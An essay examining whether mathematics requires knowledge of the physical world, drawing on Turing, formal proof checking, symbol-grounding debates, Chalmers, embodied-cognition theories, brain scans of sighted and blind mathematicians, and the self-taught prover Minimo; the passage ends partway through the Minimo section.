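# Whether mathematics requires knowledge of the physical world, and whether mathematical ability can be shown through messages alone

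## The question, and what a formal proof is

Mathematicians settle their questions by proof, and a proof does not seem to need laboratories, instruments or observations. Could a system with no senses, no body and no knowledge of the physical world therefore do advanced mathematics? And if it could only exchange messages with others, could it show them that it had done so?

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, considered a version of this question in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory (reprinted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, 2004). He first considered building a thinking machine by replacing each part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, which would put people in some danger, and it would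 still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but far too slow. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

Turing listed five fields in which such a brain could work: games such as chess and bridge, learning languages, translation, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography had the advantage of needing little contact with the outside world, which translation and mathematics shared "to a lesser extent". A chess machine, for instance, needs only eyes that can tell positions apart on a special board and a way to announce its moves. Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive feat, but that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Programs now learn language mostly from text,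 which counts against his view. He added that the machine should preferably keep to branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams, but gave no other reason for ranking mathematics below chess.

Turing expected the most from cryptography, because he saw a close parallel with physics. He compared the system of encipherment to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the day's key to a physical constant that has to be determined. A codebreaker does something much like science using only strings of letters.

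### Four claims that can come apart

Someone who says that mathematics does not need the world may mean any of these:

- Mathematical truth does not depend on the physical world.
- A system can learn mathematics without knowledge of the world.
- A system that already has the skill can do the work, finding and proving theorems, without such knowledge.
- A system can show its results to others by messages alone.

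A system has *message-only access* if its only contact with others is sending and receiving strings of symbols. Turing tried a similar arrangement with chess. A player exchanged moves with an opponent in another room, and could find it hard to tell whether the moves came from a person's own play or from written instructions that someone was following by hand.

The claim that mathematical truth does not depend on physics is the easiest to grant, but very little follows from it. Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999) accept it in full in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, but they hold that people can learn about numbers and sets only through physical objects such as fingers, tally sticks, computers and brains. Nobody has tested a computer on every sum it can do, so anyone who trusts its answers is trusting the physics of the machine as well as logic. In a passage that circulated in a 2020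 online discussion, *David Deutsch's claim about "mathematicians' misconception"*, Deutsch adds that different physical laws would change which statements are provable but not which are true. In the same discussion, Joe Shipman (2020) expressed the opposing intuition that what people accept as a valid argument depends on physics only to the extent that minds and written symbols need some physics to exist.

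A pocket calculator depends on the laws of physics to add correctly, but it does not have to know any of them. Deutsch and his co-authors argue that the person who trusts the machine needs physical knowledge. Their argument leaves open whether the machine needs any.

How someone learns mathematics is a separate question from how they justify it. Philosophers call a belief justified *a priori* when the reasons for it come from understanding it and thinking about it, without observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives 2 + 2 = 4 as an example and contrasts it with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four quarts. The second claim has to be tested by measurement, and it is false for water and carbon tetrachloride, but nobody treats the shortfall as evidence against arithmetic. The same entry notes that a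 person may need experience to acquire the concepts in a statement, or the skill of constructing proofs, without using that experience as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* includes this distinction in its definition, which disregards the experience of learning the language. Calling mathematics a priori therefore leaves open whether a system could learn it without experience of the world. Some philosophers reject the a priori altogether. Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, describes a radical empiricism, derived from W. V. Quine, that denies a priori justification of any sort.

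Turing separated learning from doing. He used "interference" for anything from outside that changes a machine's behaviour, and observed that a man who is concentrating and shutting out distractions approximates a machine without interference. But how he behaves while concentrating depends largely on earlier interference, including his education.

Doing mathematics and showing a proof can also occur separately. Deutsch and his co-authors predicted that quantum computers would prove theorems by methods that nobody could check step by step, because the written steps would fill the observable universe many times over. The machine would then have proved the theorem with no list of steps to send. In the more familiar opposite case, someone copies a proof from a book and sends it to a stranger, who then has good reason to believe the theorem but no reason to believe that the sender can do mathematics.

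For each of these claims, it also matters whether world knowledge is necessary or only useful. It is necessary for a piece of mathematics if no system could do it without that knowledge, and useful if it makes the work faster or more likely to succeed. Human mathematicians grow up with bodies, among objects and other people, so it is hard to tell from their work which is true. A single system that did the mathematics without world knowledge would show that such knowledge is unnecessary, though it might still be useful. Turing used the word "preferably" in his advice about diagrams, so that advice was about usefulness.

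### Formal systems and formal proofs

The best argument that mathematics doesn't require knowledge of the physical world comes from logic. A *formal system* consists of a fixed set of symbols, some starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The last statement is the theorem.

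The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must also be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A mechanical procedure can then decide whether any finite list of statements is a proof by checking each statement in turn. This holds even for systems with infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has one axiom of induction for every formula of a certain kind, and recognising such an axiom is still routine.

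In 1936, Turing gave "mechanical" the exact meaning used here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* describes his imaginary machine, which reads, erases and prints single symbols on a paper tape, moves the tape left or right, and follows a finite table of instructions. A method is mechanical if such a machine can carry it out. A *proof checker* is a program that tests formal proofs mechanically.

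A complete example fits in five lines. The symbols are 0, S, +, =, brackets, and the letters a and b, which act as blanks. There are two axioms:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

There are also two rules. *Substitution* allows writing the same expression in place of every occurrence of a letter in an earlier line. *Replacement* allows writing the right side of an equation on the list in place of its left side in another line. The theorem is S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)).

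| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + S(b) = S(a + b) | axiom |
| 2 | S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) | substitution in line 1: S(0) for a, 0 for b |
| 3 | a + 0 = a | axiom |
| 4 | S(0) + 0 = S(0) | substitution in line 3: S(0) for a |
| 5 | S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)) | replacement in line 2, using line 4 |

A program checks lines 1 and 3 by comparing them with the stored axioms. For line 2, it copies line 1, replaces every a with S(0) and every b with 0, and compares the result with line 2, character by character. It checks line 4 the same way. For line 5, it finds the string S(0) + 0 between the outer brackets on the right of line 2, replaces it with S(0), and compares the result with line 5.

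Most people will read S as "the number after", so that S(0) is 1, S(S(0)) is 2, and the list proves that 1 + 1 = 2. Checking the proof does not depend on that reading. If every 0 is replaced with a star and every + with a hash, in both the axioms and the proof, each comparison gives the same result. One could also read 0 as an empty string of beads, S as adding a bead, and + as joining two strings. Logicians routinely use this freedom. For example, they can translate a simple theory of ancestors into arithmetic, and the encyclopedia's entry on Gödel notes that this does not make the ancestors numbers.

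Both axioms are in Lean, under the names add_zero and add_succ. Lean is a proof checker that mathematicians and AI companies now use for research results. The Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* gives the axioms in almost the same form as above.

Such a simple sum needs a detailed proof partly because of a small gap that Klev traces through the history of philosophy in *Sind die Zahlformeln beweisbar?* (German for "Are numerical formulas provable?"). Kant held that equations such as 7 + 5 = 12 are immediately evident and have no proof. The logician Gottlob Frege replied that 135,664 + 37,863 = 173,527 is not evident to anyone at a glance, and that any line between easy and hard sums would be arbitrary, so if the hard ones need proof, the easy ones do too. Leibniz had already offered a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. He defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, then rewrote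 2 + 2 as 2 + 1 + 1, then as 3 + 1, then as 4. Frege noticed that Leibniz had assumed, without justifying it, that 2 + (1 + 1) is the same as (2 + 1) + 1.

The gap is easy to miss because anyone who has handled coins or pebbles knows that regrouping them does not change how many there are, so a reader can supply the step without noticing. Physical knowledge might enter a proof this way even when the proof seems to contain none. A proof checker would have rejected the line where Leibniz skips this step. Klev closes the gap with the two addition axioms above and gets from 2 + 2 to 4 in seven substitutions, each justified by a definition.

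Formal proof is not the same thing as truth. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system (one that never proves both a statement and its negation) in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. Another system can always prove a truth that the first one misses, if only by taking it as an axiom, so the theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, as people often think. It does show that a machine with one fixed set of axioms will never prove certain truths of arithmetic, and neither will a human who keeps to the same axioms.

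### What symbol matching leaves out

Metamath is an online library of more than 26,000 formal proofs that a reader can follow by matching symbols. The proofs start from the axioms of logic and set theory, and the only operation to follow is substitution. Metamath's contributors advise newcomers to ignore what the symbols mean, and even suggest starting with a proof in which all of them are unfamiliar. They also say that following the steps will not give anyone the understanding that takes a mathematician years of study. They call knowing which substitutions to make "the hard part", and explain that people made intelligent guesses and then verified that the guesses worked.

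Proving that 2 + 2 = 4 takes far longer from set theory than from two rules of addition. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a user of the library, Anarcocap-socdem (2024), posted the program's count for the set theory proof. The proof rests on 619 earlier theorems and 12,178 steps, or about 5.9 trillion steps if each theorem is proved from the axioms every time it is used. A person who read all 5.9 trillion steps would probably learn nothing more about the number four.

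Finding a proof does not strictly require understanding either. Turing pointed out in 1948 that one could build a logical system into a machine and have it try every possible arrangement of choices, in order, until it proved a theorem of the form one wanted. Given unlimited time, this method finds any proof that exists, and it uses no knowledge of the world beyond whatever shaped the axioms. But the arrangements multiply at every step that offers a choice, so a long proof may be out of reach in practice. Turing thought the method would succeed in a number of cases, but expected that people would probably use more complicated searches in practice. Even a year of searching without success would not show that no proof exists, since the machine could be one step away from finding it. A machine can test whether something is a proof, but Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that systems as strong as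 formal arithmetic usually have no such test for whether something is a theorem.

Turing used "discipline" to mean following instructions exactly, and "initiative" to mean whatever else intelligence requires. He admitted that this would have to serve as a definition. Knowledge of the world might help with the guessing much more than with the checking.

The rules also don't determine which theorem to prove. Line 4 of the table above, S(0) + 0 = S(0), is a theorem, and so are endless others of no interest to anyone. The rules don't determine the axioms either. As Metamath's contributors point out, people used numbers for centuries before set theory existed. Mathematicians then worked backwards from the numbers to axioms that would yield them.

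Deciding what is worth proving, and for whom, requires a different kind of knowledge from facts about coins or liquids. *Physical knowledge* is knowledge of objects, space, motion, measurement and natural law, such as the fact that liquids totaling four quarts may measure less once mixed. *Social knowledge* is knowledge of people and institutions, including what readers already know, what has already been published and what counts as new. An example is knowing that number theorists will accept a certain step without proof, while students will not. World knowledge covers both kinds, but a system could have plenty of one and little of the other.

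When Turing compared his machine with a university graduate, he wrote mostly about social contact. The graduate has spent twenty years or more in contact with other people, some of whom were deliberately trying to change his behavior. He has learned routines that the whole community knows, and he can vary and recombine them. Turing wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that the community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. On this account, a brain without a body would be limited more by isolation from other people than by being unable to move around.

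Messages can supply colleagues, though, and physics textbooks too. A system that can only exchange messages might still read a great deal about falling bodies and boiling water, so depriving it of senses does not by itself keep it from knowing about the physical world. Anyone who wants to test whether mathematics can do without physical knowledge also has to control what the messages contain.

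## Whether mathematical concepts need senses or a body

A proof checker accepts the short proof that 1 + 1 = 2 whatever its symbols mean, but a person who writes out the same proof is thinking about numbers. Perhaps having the concept of a number takes more than using its symbol correctly, and perhaps the rest comes from seeing and handling things. If so, a system without senses could print theorems without understanding them, and it might eventually make mistakes as a result.

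*Grounding* is a connection between a symbol and what it stands for, through perception, action or something else. People who say that mathematics needs senses or a body usually mean that only perception or action can ground mathematical symbols.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, using the example of someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters, so the person never learns what any of them mean. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) puts the problem more generally: how can the symbols inside an AI system mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them? Harnad was writing about the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, as a proof checker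 does.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's remedy, which started from the senses. A creature or robot first learns to tell its sensory inputs apart and to identify them. It forms sensory copies of things, then reduces these to the features that distinguish a category. The reduced copies ground a basic set of symbols, and the rest of the language comes from combining symbols. In Harnad's example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description. Mathematics has a similar layered structure. "Prime" is defined in terms of multiplication, and multiplication in terms of addition, so on Harnad's account only a few basic concepts would need a direct link to the senses.

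*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) limits the symbol grounding problem, which is how words get connected to the things they refer to, to words that refer to something. You can point to a cat, but words like "if" have only uses, which formal rules can describe. Number words are hard to place in this scheme. You can point to seven cats but not to seven itself, and in a formal system the symbols 7 and + have only their rules. If a mathematician's "seven" works like "if", it doesn't need sensory grounding by Harnad's own criterion. Harnad also distinguishes what a system can do from whether it understands. He denies that GPT-4, the OpenAI model he was talking to, understood anything, but he called its ability with words astounding.

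In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied the grounding problem to *language models*, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but excels at finding patterns, and in time it can predict one islander's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

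The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which it has often seen before. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

The computational linguists Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds. They define meaning as the relation between form and what the speaker is trying to convey, which lies outside language. They argue that someone who sees only form has no evidence of that intent, and that more text doesn't help. They add that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learned the names of objects from a person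 attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies tested only human children, so they don't show whether another kind of learner could learn from less.

The "something outside language" does not have to be physical. Bender and Koller's examples include bank accounts, computer file systems and a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. The whole numbers would fit on this list, and elsewhere in the paper Bender and Koller refer to "the world of arithmetic". So one could accept their theory of meaning and still think that mathematics needs no senses, provided that a system can get from strings to that abstract world, which they argued a language model could not do.

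### The arithmetic prediction

In an appendix, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, five times with the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once it gave no number and began a story instead. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

Bender and Koller's prediction was wrong. In the same year, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text but could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples. Language models now do research mathematics, but many of the newer ones are also trained on tasks with a reward, so GPT-3 is a cleaner test of the prediction as they worded it. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1 when it made arithmetic mistakes, and took this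 as a sign that it was calculating rather than recalling a memorised table of answers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a system that had memorised only the single-digit sums and applied them column by column could make the same mistake. But that system would still have most of the method for adding numbers it had never seen.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, attributes the failed prediction to neglect of *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Astronomers were once in much the same position as the octopus. They could watch lights move across the sky but not touch or influence them, and their theories were wrong for centuries. Copernicus's first models even predicted the data less well than the best Earth-centred ones. A preference for simple theories can help a learner choose among the endless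 theories that fit its data. Guerzhoy concludes that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus could not do the same with the messages on its cable.

This reply works much better for arithmetic than for physical objects such as coconuts. Bender and Koller had argued that people always find new things to talk about, so an octopus that had not learned meanings would have to memorise infinitely many replies. There are infinitely many sums too, but the two addition axioms of the earlier proof cover all of them. A learner that prefers short explanations has good reason to adopt something equivalent to those axioms, and would then have little left to learn about addition. An octopus could not work out from any short rule how heavy a coconut is or whether a bear can climb.

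Bender and Koller could still say that giving the right answer does not show that a machine knows what "eight" means. They anticipated a similar problem with translation. They wrote that if programs trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. They could defend their view of meaning against GPT-3 in the same way, by saying that correct arithmetic does not require understanding, but then their view would no longer imply anything about whether a machine can do arithmetic.

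### Whether a proof checker supplies grounding

Bender and Koller's discussion of computer code offers a better defence. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a language model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without examples of what the programs do when run, and is then asked what a program will output. They call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training would have shown the model how to execute code, and they use it to argue that training on code alone doesn't teach a model what the code means.

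Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Such a learner would have "partial grounding" in addition to form.

Bender and Koller concede that unit tests can supply partial grounding. If so, worked sums can too, because a unit test is a string that gives an input with its correct output, and so is a line like "3 + 5 = 8" in a schoolbook. GPT-3 must have read a great many such lines. Bender and Koller could say that nobody had equipped GPT-3 to treat them as tests. But it learned to add anyway, so either it didn't need to be equipped that way or ordinary training on text had done it.

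Systems that search for formal proofs often get something closer to a unit test than schoolbook sums are. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards the ones that earn a reward. A prover, meaning here a system that writes candidate proofs, can train this way with a proof checker providing the reward. The checker's verdict depends on whether the proof follows the rules, not on what a person would be likely to write next, so a proof that reads exactly like a good one can still fail. Because the developers connect the verdict directly to the reward, the prover meets Bender and Koller's condition about equipment, and by their own standard it is not learning from form alone.

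It is less clear what the checker's verdicts ground, because they connect a string with the rules but do not show whether the prover is working on numbers or on strings of beads. Bender and Koller reject the idea that meaning could be a relation between sentences and some "deep syntax", and they might say that provability is such a relation. But they also accept that the meaning of a Java program is no more than the outputs it gives for its inputs, and a proof checker is a program too. A prover can also have Lean evaluate 3 + 5 and get 8 back, which seems to provide as much grounding as a unit test. Confusing numbers with beads does no harm in a proof, because whatever follows from the axioms is true of anything that satisfies them.

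Gödel's theorem limits this kind of grounding, since a checker with fixed axioms can never settle some statements of arithmetic. Anyone who thinks those statements are still true or false has an idea of the whole numbers that goes beyond what the checker can establish. The senses don't obviously provide that idea either, since nobody has perceived infinitely many objects.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent system needs grounding, a connection to something outside its symbols, but that this need not be the physical world. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict human language very well, but that the other three do. A system that only knows which symbols tend to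 occur together cannot rank one situation above another, and it cannot learn about causes unless it acts and sees what happens. An environment with consistent rules can make both possible, even if it is entirely digital. Their examples include programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error, and language models that generated their own training data and kept what a "grounded verifier" approved. A proof checker is a good example of such a verifier.

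Much of the argument depends on definitions, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but argue that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. Even if that is true of intelligence in general, geometry may still need it. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a simulated world that is both rich and consistent is hard to build. This concession matters less for mathematics, because a formal system is a consistent environment that can be written on a page.

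### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) considers the thesis that nothing can think unless it has, or once had, the capacity to sense. He defines sensing broadly to make the thesis as plausible as possible. Inputs from outside, sensory experience, or picture-like mental representation would each count, and the bodily senses are included along with sight and hearing. A *pure thinker* is a being that can think but has never had any of these, not even mental imagery. The thesis is false if a pure thinker is possible.

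In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in air he cannot feel, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers notes that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses but isn't using them. Aquinas held that everything in the human intellect had first been in the senses, but that this was not true of angels.

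Chalmers begins by imagining a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. This description seems coherent, and Chalmers argues that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason.

*Strong concept empiricism* is the view that sensory experience or representation forms part of every concept. *Weak concept empiricism* is the view that this is true of only some concepts. The weak view is plausible for "red", which someone who has never seen colour could not fully possess. A pure thinker would be impossible only if the strong view were true, including for "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended the strong view for human beings. Chalmers replies that the evidence on human cognition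 favours mathematical concepts not tied to any particular sense, and that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have such concepts.

He finds the same gap in other theories. There are good arguments that having the concept of water requires some connection to actual water, directly or through other people, but it is much harder to argue this about the concepts of two and plus. Theories that tie thought to the body or to tools are also persuasive as claims about some thoughts, but not as claims about all thoughts.

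Geometry is a harder case, because the concepts "line" and "inside" may depend partly on seeing and moving through space. Chalmers suspects that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceptual experience, and that a pure thinker would lack that part. It could still have a mathematical conception of space. For example, it could treat a point in the plane as a pair of numbers (x, y), and the circle of radius 1 as all the pairs for which x² + y² = 1. To find where the line y = x meets the circle, it would substitute x for y, get 2x² = 1, and solve for x. This calculation doesn't require knowing what a circle looks like. Much of modern geometry can be done this way, though a person might see at a glance what the pure thinker has to calculate, and might think of conjectures that would not occur to it.

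Because a pure thinker cannot receive messages, Chalmers compares language models with a *pure thinker/talker*, which can also read and write language through a digital channel that involves no seeing or hearing. With this message-only access, it could learn mathematical results from other people's reports, notice patterns in its inputs and form theories about what causes them. It could even refer to things it has never perceived, such as water or Barack Obama, because the people who send the messages have the necessary connections to those things. It would still not fully grasp "red", and might not fully grasp space.

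Chalmers calls his own arguments far from conclusive. Even if a machine that does mathematics without senses is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone could build one. Imagining a being that already thinks about primes doesn't explain how it came to think about them. At most, the argument supports the claim that a skilled system could *do* mathematics without senses, but it leaves open whether anything could *learn* mathematics that way.

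Chalmers discusses some early evidence from machines on whether senses are useful even if they aren't necessary. In 2023, GPT-4 came in a version that took only text and a *multimodal* version that also took images. The two usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardised tests such as law school exams. Where the multimodal version was ahead, Chalmers suggests, its training images may have contained facts missing from the training text. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that language models trained on text about colours or spatial directions arranged those colours or directions internally in almost the same pattern as multimodal models did. This makes it less obvious that a system trained only on text can't acquire spatial concepts.

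But the text came from people who could see. Chalmers grants that "an indirect sort of sensory grounding" is at work when a language model trains on descriptions of what people perceive. The comparison shows only that a model doesn't need a camera of its own, since it may still depend on what other people have seen.

### Mathematics as bodily metaphor

In their 2000 book *Where Mathematics Comes From*, the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez gave the most detailed account of how mathematics might depend on the body. They argue that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors that carry over the structure of bodily experience. Arithmetic, on their account, draws on four activities: collecting objects, building objects out of parts, measuring with a stick, and moving along a path. Adding is putting two collections together, and subtracting is taking one away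 from another. A collection can't contain minus three objects, so people understand negative numbers as points on a path, on the other side of the starting point from the positive numbers. Further metaphors build on these. For example, people understand infinite sets and limits by treating a process that never ends as if it had a final result.

Lakoff and Núñez conclude that human beings can know only the mathematics that human brains and bodies have made. If they are right, an axiom such as a + 0 = a summarises earlier experience with piles of objects and movement along paths, and a system without a body has the axiom but lacks that experience.

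Some of the evidence comes from gestures. The modern textbook definition of a continuous function requires that for every margin of error in the output there is a small enough margin in the input, and it doesn't mention motion. Yet in a study published in 2013, Tyler Marghetis and Núñez found that graduate students in mathematics traced movement with their hands as they talked about such concepts while proving a theorem. Gestures may also help people learn. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues reported in 2009 that children learned more from a lesson on problems like 6 + 3 + 4 = ? + 4 if they had to make a hand movement that grouped the 6 and the 3. Researchers who study algebra have found that people solve equations by covertly "moving" the symbols, and that real motion can affect this process.

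Mathematicians who reviewed the book found mathematical errors in its first printing, and several objected to its philosophy. Explaining how people come to understand a theorem does not explain why the theorem is true. Lakoff and Núñez worked out most of their metaphors by analysing mathematical ideas and how people write about them. This method can show that a metaphor fits, but not that anyone needs it or that no other metaphor would fit as well. The gesture studies are better evidence of how people think, but a student who moves her hand to show a curve approaching a point may be using the gesture to remember or explain an idea she could have without it.

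Arithmetic does not depend on finger counting, the body's most obvious contribution to it. According to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, blind children are less likely than sighted children to count on their fingers, but they do as well or better at counting, mental arithmetic and finding the midpoint between two numbers.

### Mathematicians in the scanner

If advanced mathematics grew out of bodily or spatial experience, one might expect traces of that in the brain. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The participants heard a statement, had four seconds to think, and then judged it true, false or meaningless.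 Some statements came from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry. Others tested general knowledge, such as the claim that ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who could not pay their debts.

Mathematicians correctly judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge ones. The comparison group correctly judged 64% of the general-knowledge statements but only 37% of the mathematical ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When mathematicians thought about mathematics, areas in the parietal, lower temporal and frontal lobes became active on both sides of the brain. All four branches of mathematics activated these areas, with a little extra activity for geometry. Easy mathematical statements activated them more than hard general-knowledge statements did, so difficulty does not explain the activity.

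The brain areas that process sentences and general knowledge played almost no part while the mathematicians were thinking, although some were active while they listened. The areas active during thinking overlapped with those that people use for simple calculation and recognising numerals. This held even after Amalric and Dehaene removed every statement with an indirect reference to numbers. They conclude that advanced mathematics grows out of old brain circuits for number and space, and relies little on language.

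That conclusion doesn't fit either side's view well. A language model learns mathematics from language, but a mathematician's brain apparently handles it differently. Still, a scan shows which areas a person uses, and another system might get the same results by other means. Those who think mathematics depends on the body can point out that nearby parts of the parietal lobe help to guide the eyes and hands. But the circuits might represent number and space abstractly, without depending on any particular sense.

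Young children's brains show a similar layout. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned children up to three times, a year apart, from the end of preschool to second grade, for 149 scans in total. The children judged spoken statements about arithmetic, geometry, general knowledge and social life. In the first scans, at age five or six, a network much like the adult one already responded to mathematics, before school refined it, and one region on the left side responded more to geometry than to arithmetic. But by age five, a child has had years of looking, grasping and crawling, so these results cannot show how much of the network is inborn and how much was learned through the senses.

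### Blind mathematicians

Blindness takes away the sense people most often associate with geometry. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, repeated the scanning experiment with three blind men who had advanced training in mathematics. The first had lost his sight gradually between three and ten, and taught arithmetic and geometry at a leading French university. The second had become blind at eleven and was known for a major breakthrough in contact geometry. The third, blind from birth, had a doctorate on the lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and worked as a research engineer. The researchers compared them with 15 sighted mathematicians on the difficult statements from the earlier study, and with 14 on simpler ones, such as algebraic identities and facts about triangles.

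| | Blind between 3 and 10 | Blind at 11 | Blind from birth | Sighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics | 66.7% | 78.6% | 44.4% | 63% |
| Difficult general knowledge | 62.5% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 65% |
| Simple geometry | 100% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 79.9% |

Across all the simpler statements, the blind and sighted groups both averaged 78.6%. The blind men used much the same brain areas as sighted mathematicians, except that the man who was blind from birth found the difficult statements hard and showed little of the usual activity for them. This may be because he had less mathematical training than the other two. On the simpler statements, his brain activity looked like everyone else's.

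All three men also used parts of the occipital cortex, which processes vision in sighted people. Amalric and colleagues could not tell why. The men might have been forming mental images, or the area might have taken on a related function, such as handling shapes, or an unrelated one. The man who had never seen anything reported no imagery for the difficult statements but vivid imagery for simpler ones about trigonometry, complex numbers and geometry, so some kind of spatial imagery may not need sight.

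Amalric and colleagues say that their results refute a link between mathematical expertise and visual experience. That claim is too strong for a study of three people. But one good case is enough to show that sight isn't *necessary*, and the man blind from birth is a good case for school-level geometry. The evidence on research mathematics comes from the other two, who could see for years as children. Finding out whether sight is useful would take much larger groups.

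Several other notable mathematicians were blind. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in his first year of life, became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge, where he also lectured on light, lenses and the rainbow. The Russian topologist Lev Pontryagin was blind too, as was the French geometer Bernard Morin, who lost his sight at about six. Morin became known for work on one of the most visual problems in topology, turning a sphere inside out. The surface may pass through itself but must never tear or crease, and most sighted people find the process very hard to picture even with drawings. Amalric and colleagues credit Morin with the first construction, though histories of the problem usually credit several mathematicians, including Arnold Shapiro.

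Other findings suggest that sight does help with some spatial tasks. In the study *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability*, people who had become blind early in life did worse than others at exploring a solid by touch and picking out the shape of its cross-section. The researchers think these participants more likely had trouble working out the flat shape from the solid than recognising the solid itself, and that the load on working memory may have contributed. The title of another study, *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers in visually impaired children*, states a similar conclusion about numbers, which people tend to associate with positions in space. A child might arrange numbers differently in her mind and still add them correctly, as the results on blind children's arithmetic suggest.

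All of these people had other senses. Morin could run his hands over a model, and Saunderson could walk across a room. Someone who loses one sense can still learn about space through the others, so a mathematician who lacks one sense shows at most that mathematics does not depend on that sense. Even Helen Keller, who was both deaf and blind, had touch, taste, smell and the feeling of her own body, and she was not born deaf or blind.

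Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Even if he is right, this would not settle whether mathematical concepts need senses, because the human brain might need sensory input to grow. A machine has no such need, and its builders can leave out every sense. They can also choose each string it learns from, which nobody could do with a child.

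## Learning mathematics from rules alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a program that learned mathematics without reading any human text. Researchers at Stanford University and Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology gave it the axioms of one small area of mathematics and a proof checker. Minimo had to make up its own theorems and learn to prove them.

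### How Minimo learns

Minimo uses one small language model with about 8.45 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These start at random values, and the model then trains only on formulas and proofs it has produced itself, whereas language models normally learn from text that people wrote.

Minimo begins by writing *conjectures*, statements that might turn out to be theorems. A random model produces gibberish, so a second program works out which symbols could legally come next, and the model can choose only among those. For example, after "0 =", the next symbol has to begin an expression for a number, so the model cannot write another equals sign. Every finished conjecture is therefore well formed, though most are false. Minimo throws away any conjecture still unfinished after 150 characters, which happens less than 10% of the time.

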